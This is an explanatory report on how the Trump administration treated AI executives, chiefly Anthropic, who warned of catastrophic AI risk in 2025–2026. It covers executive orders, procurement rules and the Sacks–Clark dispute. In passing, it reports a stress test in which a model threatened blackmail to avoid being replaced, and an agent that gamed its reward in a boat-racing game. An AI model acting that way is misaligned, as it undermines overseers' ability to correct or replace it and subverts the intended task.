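# The political costs of warning about catastrophic AI risk under the Trump administration, 2025 to 2026

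## What AI executives had been saying, and what changed in Washington in January 2025

The heads of several companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have said publicly that the technology could kill enormous numbers of people or that humans could lose control of it. Since January 2025, President Donald Trump's administration and its allies have attacked some of those executives as fear-mongers who want rules that suit their own companies. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, has received most of the criticism.

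Catastrophic-risk talk means public statements that advanced AI could cause mass death, loss of human control or a comparable disaster. The term excludes warnings about lost jobs, biased software or faked images, although politicians often group all these warnings together. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The US frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few others.

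### The warnings of 2023

The best-known piece of catastrophic-risk talk is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the San Francisco nonprofit released on May 30, 2023. "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," it begins, and it goes on to set that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, as Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported for The New York Times. The company signatories included these, with the titles the Center gives them:

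| Company | Signatories |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman (CEO), Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist), Mira Murati (CTO) |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis (CEO of DeepMind), Shane Legg (chief AGI scientist), Lila Ibrahim (COO), James Manyika (senior vice president) |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei (CEO), Daniela Amodei (president) |
| Microsoft | Kevin Scott (CTO), Eric Horvitz (chief scientific officer) |
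| xAI | Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu (co-founders) |

Meta was the conspicuous absence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that none of its leaders had signed.

The 2023 statement doesn't call for licenses, reporting rules or a pause, so signing it placed no legal obligation on a company. Its signatories came from across the industry, including xAI, whose founder Elon Musk later joined Trump's government. Signing it can't explain why the administration later quarreled with Anthropic far more than with the other companies, since they had all signed.

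Two weeks before the statement came out, Altman had given a Senate subcommittee much the same warning in milder words. He testified that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks" of increasingly powerful systems (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). Asked about his greatest fear, he said that if the technology went wrong "it can go quite wrong", and that OpenAI wanted "to be vocal about that" (CBS News, *Father of ChatGPT*).

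The senators thanked Altman for his warnings. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, calls him "very constructive in calling attention to the pitfalls as well as the promise". The senior Republican, Josh Hawley, wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. Blumenthal described the approach as "very deeply and broadly bipartisan". He explained that Congress had failed to act on social media in time and did not want to repeat the mistake. An executive who warned about AI was telling both parties something they already wanted to hear, and no administration policy discouraged this.

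However, Blumenthal said that perhaps his "biggest nightmare" was the loss of millions of jobs, and most of the harms he listed were familiar, such as voice cloning and housing discrimination. The hearing is good evidence that a chief executive could call AI dangerous in Washington without being punished, but weaker evidence that senators believed AI could cause human extinction.

On September 13, 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer asked a closed meeting of mostly technology CEOs whether government had a role in regulating AI. Schumer said everyone raised their hand, according to the Brennan Center's *Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation*.

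Some people were already suspicious. The Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, reported concerns that Congress was deferring too much to corporate power. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused Big Tech and the "Radical Left" of working together toward AI regulation that would hurt entrepreneurs and help China, according to the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. The administration's allies would later make a similar charge, but Cruz was in the minority when he made his, and an executive could ignore him with little risk.

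### Biden's order and its removal

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden wrote part of the executives' worry into federal policy with Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defines a class of large models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping non-experts build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or by automating powerful cyberattacks. Its third example is the loss-of-control scenario, in which a model permits "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

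Companies developing such models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the finished model from theft, and what they found in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Until the department set its own criteria, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which only the richest developers could afford at the time. The threshold was lower, 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The rule did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

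The order's eight guiding principles also cover workers, consumers, privacy and civil rights, and the civil-rights passage builds on an earlier Biden order about racial equity. This gave a Republican successor reasons to dislike the order that were unrelated to extinction risk.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists 78 revocations, and the AI order is the fifty-ninth, between an order on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The racial-equity order is on the same list. Trump's stated reasons concern diversity programs, the border and climate regulation, and none is specific to AI. The revocation alone is therefore very weak evidence of how the new administration regarded people who warn of catastrophe.

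Trump signed a replacement order three days later, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It set a US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It also called for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The word "safe" appears only once in the order, in the title of the one Trump had just revoked.

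Three White House officials then had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with the new policy or hindered it. Agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind those measures where the law allowed, and to grant exemptions until the changes took effect. The same officials had 180 days, until July 22, to write an action plan. These steps did not outlaw safety testing, but safety measures now had to pass a review that judged them by their effect on American dominance in AI.

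### Opportunity against safety

On February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance made the argument that the January orders had mostly left out. He was speaking at the AI Action Summit in Paris, one of a series of international meetings that Britain had started in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. He said he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" but to talk about "AI opportunity", according to the transcript published as Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He argued that the future of AI would go to whoever built the power plants and chip factories, and would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Deseret News (2025) reported that Vance also refused to sign the summit's final statement.

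Vance argued that AI could bring an industrial revolution on the scale of the steam engine, but only if companies took risks, and that heavy regulation this early would deter them. He said the burden would also fall unevenly, as it had under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, which left smaller firms to either pay endless compliance costs or block European users. The demand for the strictest rules, he said, very often came from the companies already on top. When "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether the rule would serve the public or the incumbent.

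This is the charge of regulatory capture, though Vance didn't use the term. Regulatory capture occurs when a firm or industry shapes public rules for its own benefit, often at the expense of competitors. Vance's question was a fair one to ask any company that lobbies for rules, but he offered little to support it as an accusation. He named no company, and his examples of burdensome law came from privacy and content moderation, not AI safety. At its original threshold, the reporting rule that Trump had just revoked would not have applied to the "startups and the grad students" Vance said he wanted to protect. A supporter of Vance could reply that the threshold could have changed, since Biden's order told the Commerce Department to keep updating its criteria.

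Vance's speech set aside warnings of catastrophic AI risk without trying to refute them. He never mentioned extinction or AI systems escaping control. The danger he described was authoritarian governments using AI for surveillance and propaganda, and he compared the technology to a saber that is dangerous only "in the wrong hands". His only explicit complaint about what AI leaders say was that those who talk about replacing workers "really miss the point". Near the end he conceded that safety concerns do not all "go out the window, but focus matters".

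Vance also tied safety to a separate grievance, ideological bias in AI. Right after the passage about incumbents, he brought up image generators that had shown George Washington as black, and promised that American AI would stay free of such bias. A company could be suspected both of seeking rules that served its own interests and of promoting progressive politics.

Supporters of the change saw it as an overdue correction. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets, called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based." Its strongest point was about China, where the developer DeepSeek had just startled the US industry with a model that came close to the best American ones. R Street argued that if cautious rules held American companies back, autocratic governments would fill the gap and set the terms for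 speech and privacy elsewhere. Someone who holds that view can accept that the warnings are sincere and still think that acting on them would be more dangerous.

In 2023, a chief executive who asked for safety rules was agreeing with the White House and with leading senators of both parties. By mid-February 2025, an executive making the same request was contradicting the vice president, who had already suggested that such requests were self-interested. No company had yet lost anything as a result.

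### David Sacks and Anthropic

David Sacks was the official who would press that suspicion hardest. Nover's *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar* describes him as a venture capitalist, a former chief operating officer of PayPal and a co-host of the podcast *All-In*. He is also a close friend of Musk. According to Fortune (2024), he raised money for Trump's campaign, including at an event in his San Francisco home, and had close ties to Vance. Trump named him White House "AI and crypto czar" on December 5, 2024.

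The job was part-time, but the January 23 order made its holder, formally the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, one of the three officials in charge of reviewing Biden's measures and writing the action plan. So when Sacks publicly accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, he was both an investor and one of the people making federal AI policy.

Sacks was a special government employee, and such employees normally work no more than 130 days in any 12 months (DL News, *President Trump’s crypto czar is stepping down*). In March 2026 he said he had used up his days. He left the post and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). He kept a formal channel to the president, but his role is now to make recommendations.

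Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They included the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Jack Clark, who later led the company's policy work. Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

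Anthropic builds a technology it calls dangerous. It argues that powerful AI will be developed whether or not any one firm abstains, so it is better for developers who care about safety to build the most advanced systems, where they can study the risks and influence the rules. Critics say the company advertises its product's power while asking for regulation its rivals will struggle to meet. Some also call its leaders doomers, a hostile label for people who think AI may destroy or disempower humanity.

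### What counts as a political cost

A displeased government can harm a company in several ways, which differ widely in how severe they are and how easy they are to prove.

Public attacks are the most visible political consequence. An official calls a company dishonest or dangerous in a speech or on social media. This may hurt the company's reputation, but it doesn't directly take anything away from the company.

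Lost access means fewer meetings with officials, fewer invitations and less influence on rules while they are being drafted. A company could also lose the chance of a seat on the science and technology council that Sacks now co-chaired, like the one the White House gave Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. This is hard to document because companies are rarely told why they weren't invited.

Lost contracts are easier to count. According to CPO Magazine, the Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic in 2026 after the company refused to let its models operate in autonomous weapons. Legal or regulatory action can also affect a company's private customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a case in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

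The immediate dispute in one of those cases was over usage restrictions, a developer's contractual limits on what customers may do with its models. In the other, it was over what a model could do. Neither was immediately about what a company had said, so counting either case as a consequence of warning about catastrophic risk would require evidence that the government would have treated a quieter company more gently.

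Another cost is the chilling effect, which is self-censorship caused by fear of punishment. It can affect people whom nobody has punished. An executive at another company might see what happened to Anthropic and cut a paragraph from a speech without any outsider knowing.

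## February to September 2025: the "woke AI" order, the state-law fight and the first friction

Anthropic's first serious disagreement with the new administration was about who should regulate AI. In spring 2025 the House passed a version of Trump's main tax and spending bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws.

### The moratorium

Most of the laws at stake did not concern catastrophic risk. Duffy reported in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* that the provision would have blocked many existing and proposed state rules, including those on sexually explicit and political deepfakes. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee also moved to tie federal funding for internet infrastructure to compliance.

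Supporters of the moratorium were responding to a real problem, the volume of state AI legislation. State legislators considered about 600 AI bills in 2024, and about 100 became law, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) in Semafor. Administration officials feared that so many state laws would confuse and slow American companies while China was catching up.

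Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the provision. According to Albergotti, this angered the White House's AI policy staff, who came to see the company as an obstacle. Most other technology chiefs also disliked some of Trump's policies but were courting the administration in the hope of influencing it from inside.

Amodei made the disagreement public in June with an essay in The New York Times, which The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes at length. He called the motives behind the moratorium "understandable" but the measure "far too blunt an instrument". AI was advancing so quickly, he wrote, that "in 10 years, all bets are off". As an example of the danger, he described a stress test in which a user tells a model with access to his emails that a newer model will soon replace it. The model threatens to reveal his affair to his wife unless he drops the plan. Amodei wrote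 that Anthropic's latest model had behaved this way a few weeks earlier.

Amodei instead proposed a federal transparency standard that would require developers to publish how they test their models and what they do about the risks they find. States could pass similarly narrow laws, which the federal standard would replace once it existed. He also praised Trump for restricting chip exports to China and for making it easier to build AI infrastructure.

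In this essay, Amodei used an example of a model resisting human control to argue against something the White House wanted, so an irritated official could have objected to the warning, the lobbying or both. But the staff Albergotti described were already angry in May, before the essay appeared, which suggests that the lobbying was enough to anger them.

The libertarian magazine Reason replied with much the same argument that Vance had made about incumbents, but applied it to Anthropic by name. *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that the company would face less competition if Amodei got his way.

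The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium from Trump's tax bill. Cruz had agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who opposed the moratorium, to cut it to five years and exempt some state laws. That deal fell apart during the overnight voting, and Blackburn joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the provision. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*, so even Cruz voted to remove it. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the result as a loss for Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House technology advisers who had backed the moratorium. The moratorium had also been a top priority for Microsoft and Meta.

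The Republican holdouts argued that the moratorium would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Blackburn worried about children's online safety and consumer privacy. Cantwell mentioned robocalls and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

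None of these arguments is about extinction or loss of control, so the vote is poor evidence that senators shared Amodei's fears. It does show that Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium, which had angered the White House, was a mainstream position that nearly the whole Senate ended up taking.

### The "woke AI" order

Three weeks later, the administration turned to the other complaint in Vance's Paris speech, ideological bias. On July 23, 2025, the day the White House released its AI action plan, Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (The White House, 2025). "Woke AI" is the administration's label for models it says are built to favor progressive views. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," Trump said, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

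The order applies to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Agency heads may buy only models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
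- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers to favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its output, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

The exception in the second principle means that the order mainly forbids hidden ideology. A developer can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers.

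The administration's case is strongest when it concerns what the government itself buys. In the order, Trump concedes that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, but argues that it is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. His best example is a real failure, an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. He also cites a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races, and one that answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. A federal employee who asks a model a historical question needs a correct answer, and any buyer could reasonably insist on one.

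The order's idea of bias is itself one-sided. It counts the use of concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI, which it calls "an existential threat to reliable AI", but it names no right-wing dogma.

The order covers purchases by executive departments, the military, independent agencies and wholly owned government corporations, but allows exceptions for national security systems. New LLM contracts must require compliance. If a vendor fails to fix a violation within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and make the vendor pay the cost of removing its model. Agencies must add the same terms to existing contracts where practicable.

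### From the order to contract terms

Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued the detailed guidance on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. Under Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, every agency buying an LLM must ask for four things:

- the developer's acceptable use policy, which contains its usage restrictions
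- technical summaries of the model, usually covering its training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask about training, system prompts, bias tests and the kinds of output that safety filters block. It can also ask about any change the developer made to comply with regulations from "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". That would cover both European rules and the state AI laws that the moratorium had failed to stop.

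Vought told agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment" so that they could terminate a contract if a vendor refused to correct a violation. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

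Lawyers disagreed about how significant this was. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* called it the federal government's "most significant regulation yet of AI", because the government buys so much that its terms can change products. But the firm also considered it fairly limited, since it bans no particular model and mostly requires vendors to provide information. Lawfare, a national security law site, complained that vendors could evaluate themselves and that existing contracts got "a free pass". The second complaint is overstated, because agencies are supposed to amend existing contracts, where practicable, before extending them.

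The Pentagon went further in January 2026. In a strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, Secretary Pete Hegseth banned models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. In the same paragraph, under a heading that dismissed "Utopian Idealism", he also rejected developers' usage restrictions, requiring models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the department 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" and 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

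In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing terms for much of the government, published a draft contract clause that combined the same two demands. The draft would have let agencies use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden vendors' safety policies, according to Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause*. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) noted that it followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", though the timing only suggests a connection and doesn't prove one.

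After industry objected, GSA issued a June draft that dropped the broad license and the mention of DEI. The draft would also give vendors written notice and a chance to fix problems before they owed removal costs (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and other companies still had complaints, on issues including open-source models and the bias principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

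The final clause took effect on October 19. It mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and required vendors to make only "reasonable efforts" to keep their models factual and objective, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. GSA also capped removal costs at 25% of the affected order. But the government kept the right to test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and to suspend the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the performance problem. The clause also overrides a vendor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

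Other agencies were writing the principles into their own purchasing rules. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its contracting staff a letter about them in May. In an October 20 memo, the Pentagon told acquisition leaders that compliance was mandatory and gave them template language, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. These are written requirements, and neither Will nor Harper reports a case of an agency cancelling a contract because a model was politically biased.

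### How a bias rule becomes leverage

Suppose an official dislikes a company because it lobbied against the moratorium. The order gives the official no power to punish lobbying, but it lets the official's agency ask for the company's usage policy, a description of its safety filters and a list of changes it made to satisfy state law. A footnote in Vought's guidance lets agencies use such disclosures more broadly when they compare bids, if the solicitation includes relevant criteria. The agency can then decide, without mentioning the lobbying, that the model isn't objective enough, and the company must change the model or risk losing the contract.

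This works because "objectivity" is hard to define. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what the word would mean when a military model assesses an adversary's intentions. Soon after the order, the Brennan Center for Justice (2025) warned that agencies would withhold contracts from companies that didn't match the agencies' own definitions. In August 2026 four civil-liberties and technology groups made a similar argument to GSA. EPIC (2026), one of the four, argued that letting the government use its own benchmarks to judge compliance with undefined standards invites "political weaponization". Developers might also alter their models to suit whichever administration is in power.

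Hegseth gave reason to worry about uneven treatment. On the day the Pentagon announced its ban on ideological tuning, he also announced that its networks would carry Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) described Grok as "noted for its partisan, even Nazi, slant". An official who applied a political-neutrality rule strictly would at least have questioned that purchase.

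This leverage has limits. The order tells the budget office to give vendors latitude and requires that they get a chance to fix violations, and vendors can satisfy much of the neutrality principle through disclosure. A company that sells nothing to the government can ignore the order. There is also no good evidence that officials used the bias rule against Anthropic. The Pentagon broke with the company in 2026 over how the military could use Claude in classified settings, and the government used a supply-chain risk designation against it (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). But the order did make "woke" an official reason to reject a product in 2025, a few months before Sacks accused Anthropic of bringing in woke AI by the back door.

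### The complaints about Anthropic

At a White House meeting in spring 2025, Trump officials also criticized Anthropic for hiring former Biden officials, according to a person who spoke to Albergotti. The hires included Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, and Ben Buchanan was an adviser. Sacks reportedly took three such hires as a sign that the company would not go along with his agenda. Anthropic also employed policy staff who had worked for Republicans, including the lobbyist Mary Croghan, so its hiring was less one-sided than the complaint implied.

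Buchanan's role led to a second grievance. He had helped design Biden's limits on exporting AI chips, and he opposed Trump's deal to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of them. Officials defended the deal as a way to crowd China out of the Gulf. Clark was more measured in public, saying he saw the appeal of an American-led AI platform. But he compared the data centers to factories that could make "both cars and tanks" and wanted their security examined closely.

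The same White House staff were annoyed by Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which was a warning about employment rather than catastrophic risk.

Amodei had also likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election, according to a Wall Street Journal profile of September 18, 2025, summarized in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (Crouse, 2025). He had publicly supported Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris (eWeek, *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*). Amodei told the Journal that neither wokeness nor opposition to it had anything to do with Anthropic's aims. That may well be true of the company, but it was unlikely to make officials forget his remark about Trump.

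The most consequential complaint was about Anthropic's usage policy. On September 17, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* that Anthropic had refused requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement. The policy prohibited domestic surveillance, which limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could do with Claude. Two anonymous senior officials said the refusals had deepened hostility to the company. They worried that it was enforcing vague rules selectively, based on politics. One said the policy amounted to a moral judgment about how police agencies do their jobs.

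The officials had a practical point. In some cases Claude was the only top-tier model cleared for top-secret work, so contractors that couldn't use it had no equal substitute. OpenAI's policy banned only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implied that legally authorized monitoring was allowed. Albergotti added that a government office using Microsoft Excel doesn't have to worry about whether it is counting weapons or pencils. The charge of political selectivity is weaker, because Anthropic's position had "long been in effect" and the report gives no example of the company allowing under Biden what it refused under Trump.

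Sorted by subject, very few of these complaints were about catastrophic risk:

| Reported grievance | Was it about catastrophic-risk talk? |
| --- | --- |
| Lobbying against the moratorium | Partly. Amodei's public argument cited a model resisting replacement, but staff were angry about the lobbying before he published it |
| Hiring Biden officials | No. The complaint was about political loyalty |
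| Opposing the Gulf chip deal | No. This was a dispute over export policy and security |
| The prediction about white-collar jobs | No. It was a warning about unemployment |
| "Feudal warlord" and support for Harris | No. These were remarks about Trump and an election |
| Limits on surveillance | No. This was a dispute over usage restrictions |
| Sacks's view of Anthropic as "doomers" | Yes, although he also objected to the regulation they wanted |

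The last of the seven rows deserves extra weight because Sacks had the most say over AI policy of any official. Crouse, citing the Journal, reported that Sacks considered Anthropic part of a group of AI doomers who were slowing progress through regulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) later wrote that the company had "rankled tech allies of Trump" by presenting itself as more safety-conscious than its rivals. Anthropic's warnings about risk therefore probably contributed to the hostility. But the company would still have had enemies in the White House if it had never mentioned catastrophe and had lobbied, hired and restricted surveillance in the same way.

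By September 2025 the hostility had done Anthropic little measurable harm. Amodei did not attend a White House dinner for technology executives early that month, but neither did Musk or Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The company was still working with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, and it had a deal to offer Claude to federal agencies for $1. Investors had just valued it at $183 billion. Albergotti thought the quality of the company's models was protecting it, but that its politics could eventually hurt its government business.

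## October 2025: Jack Clark's essay, David Sacks's attack and Anthropic's reply

At the end of September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. Three months earlier, the Senate had dropped the moratorium that would have stopped California from enforcing such a law. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. After the bill had passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it". White House officials who already saw Anthropic as an obstacle could now cite its support for a specific law.

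### October 13: Clark's essay

On October 13, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) in Import AI, his newsletter about AI research. It was the text of a talk he had given at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley.

Clark opened with a childhood memory of seeing shapes in his dark bedroom and fearing they were creatures, until he turned on the light and found a pile of clothes on a chair. He argued that with AI, people are turning on the light and finding that the creatures are there. He called today's systems "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public otherwise. He named nobody, but Sacks, an AI investor working in the White House, could easily have thought Clark meant him.

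In a preamble to the published text, Clark explained that his argument doesn't depend on the models being conscious, though the word "creature" makes it sound as if he believed they were. He is scared because the systems behave in ways that nobody can fully explain or predict, whether a model is self-aware or only imitating someone who is.

He offered three main pieces of evidence. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before. In its system card, the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes at release, Anthropic had recorded a jump in signs of situational awareness, meaning that the model sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI tool. Clark compared it to a hammer coming off a production line and announcing, "I am a hammer, how interesting!" His essay gave no numbers, so readers would have to check the system card to see how large the jump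 was.

Clark's best example came from a blog post that he and Dario Amodei published in December 2016, when they both worked at OpenAI. They had trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The boat never finished the race. It went to the middle of the course, ran over a high-score barrel, turned hard, hit some walls and caught fire, then came around to hit the barrel again, and kept repeating this. The designers had wanted the boat to win races, but they had rewarded the score, and the program learned to score points without finishing. Clark argued that a language model has the same problem, since developers train it on a reward that only correlates with being helpful.

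The boat example shows how a system can pursue the wrong goal without malice or consciousness. Clark extrapolated beyond it when he warned that a larger system with the same flaw would be dangerous.

Clark also described AI systems starting to help build their successors. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code were speeding up developers at the AI companies and writing "non-trivial chunks of code" for the tools that would train future models. He called this "AI that improves bits of the next AI", not yet "self-improving AI", and wrote that AI had been useless for the job a few years earlier. He speculated that such a system might one day think about how it would like to be designed. "Of course, it does not do this today," he wrote, but he couldn't rule it out in the future.

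The optimism in the title is mostly about the pace of progress. Clark used "technology optimist" to mean someone who thinks artificial general intelligence can be built and might arrive soon. He was also optimistic that developers could get such systems to do what people want, though he wrote that "success isn't certain".

Clark's talk counts as a warning about catastrophic risk because his central fear is that people will fail to control the AI they are building. But it is milder than the 2023 statement on extinction that Anthropic's leaders had signed. Clark didn't predict mass death or use the words "extinction", "catastrophic" or "existential".

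The essay ends with modest policy proposals. Clark wanted AI companies to spend less time pressing their own theories of how AI might go wrong and more time listening to labor groups, social groups and religious leaders. He described a schoolteacher in his wife's family who dreamed of being stuck in traffic behind a robot car, screaming and honking at it. He argued that people with such worries should make companies disclose more. Those anxious about jobs should force companies to share economic data, and those anxious about children's safety should force them to monitor for harm on their platforms. He told people worried about AI systems with the wrong goals, "Force us to publish details on this."

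Clark named no bill, not even SB 53, and he didn't ask for licenses, a pause or limits on what companies may build. He predicted a public crisis and argued for having disclosure rules in place before it came. He also wrote that such a crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that the best hope was to tell far more people what insiders were worried about. Out of context, those lines can sound like a plan to frighten the public and then regulate. Clark was the policy chief of a company that had just backed a state AI law, so his opponents were unlikely to read him charitably.

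### October 14: "fear-mongering"

Sacks answered on X the next day. Bloomberg covered his post the same day in a short item, Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," Sacks wrote. He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging startups.

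Sacks made a claim about motive, that Anthropic spreads fear to get rules that suit it. Neither of his sentences deals with the boat, Sonnet 4.5 or AI that helps to build AI. Whether Anthropic would gain from those rules doesn't depend on what Clark feels about AI.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #138 Part 2* that Sacks had praised SB 53 only a week earlier as a good candidate for a national framework. Mowshowitz is a fierce critic of Sacks and accused him of lying, so his account of Sacks's views calls for some caution. If it is right, Sacks did not strongly object to the one state bill that Anthropic had clearly endorsed.

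Clark replied in a thread on X, without the essay's imagery. He wrote that Anthropic served more than 300,000 business customers, and that working with the many startups among them had taught it the value of simple rules with a threshold to protect small companies. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. He preferred federal rules, but described SB 53 as a light measure that would produce useful evidence for a federal law. He also argued that acting now would make a "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" less likely, and said nuclear power had been regulated that way. He ended by offering to work with Sacks and his team.

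Clark told Bloomberg the attack was "perplexing". He said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and had "a slightly different view" in some, which it set out in a "substantive, fact-forward way". The Decoder also quoted him as finding it "very bizarre" that others weren't doing the same, which he thought reflected something about this moment in the country's history. He was hinting that other companies disagreed with the White House and were keeping quiet, but he gave no examples and had an obvious interest in making Anthropic look brave.

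### October 15 to 17: a "foe" of the administration

On Wednesday, Bloomberg published a column by Lee (2025), *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Lee thought that Sacks's post had intensified a frustration that had been building for months. Sacks objected to the word "target", writing on Thursday that "nothing could be further from the truth" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, Fortune). He pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. He said Anthropic's own strategy was "to position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration" (*Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, Axios, 2025).

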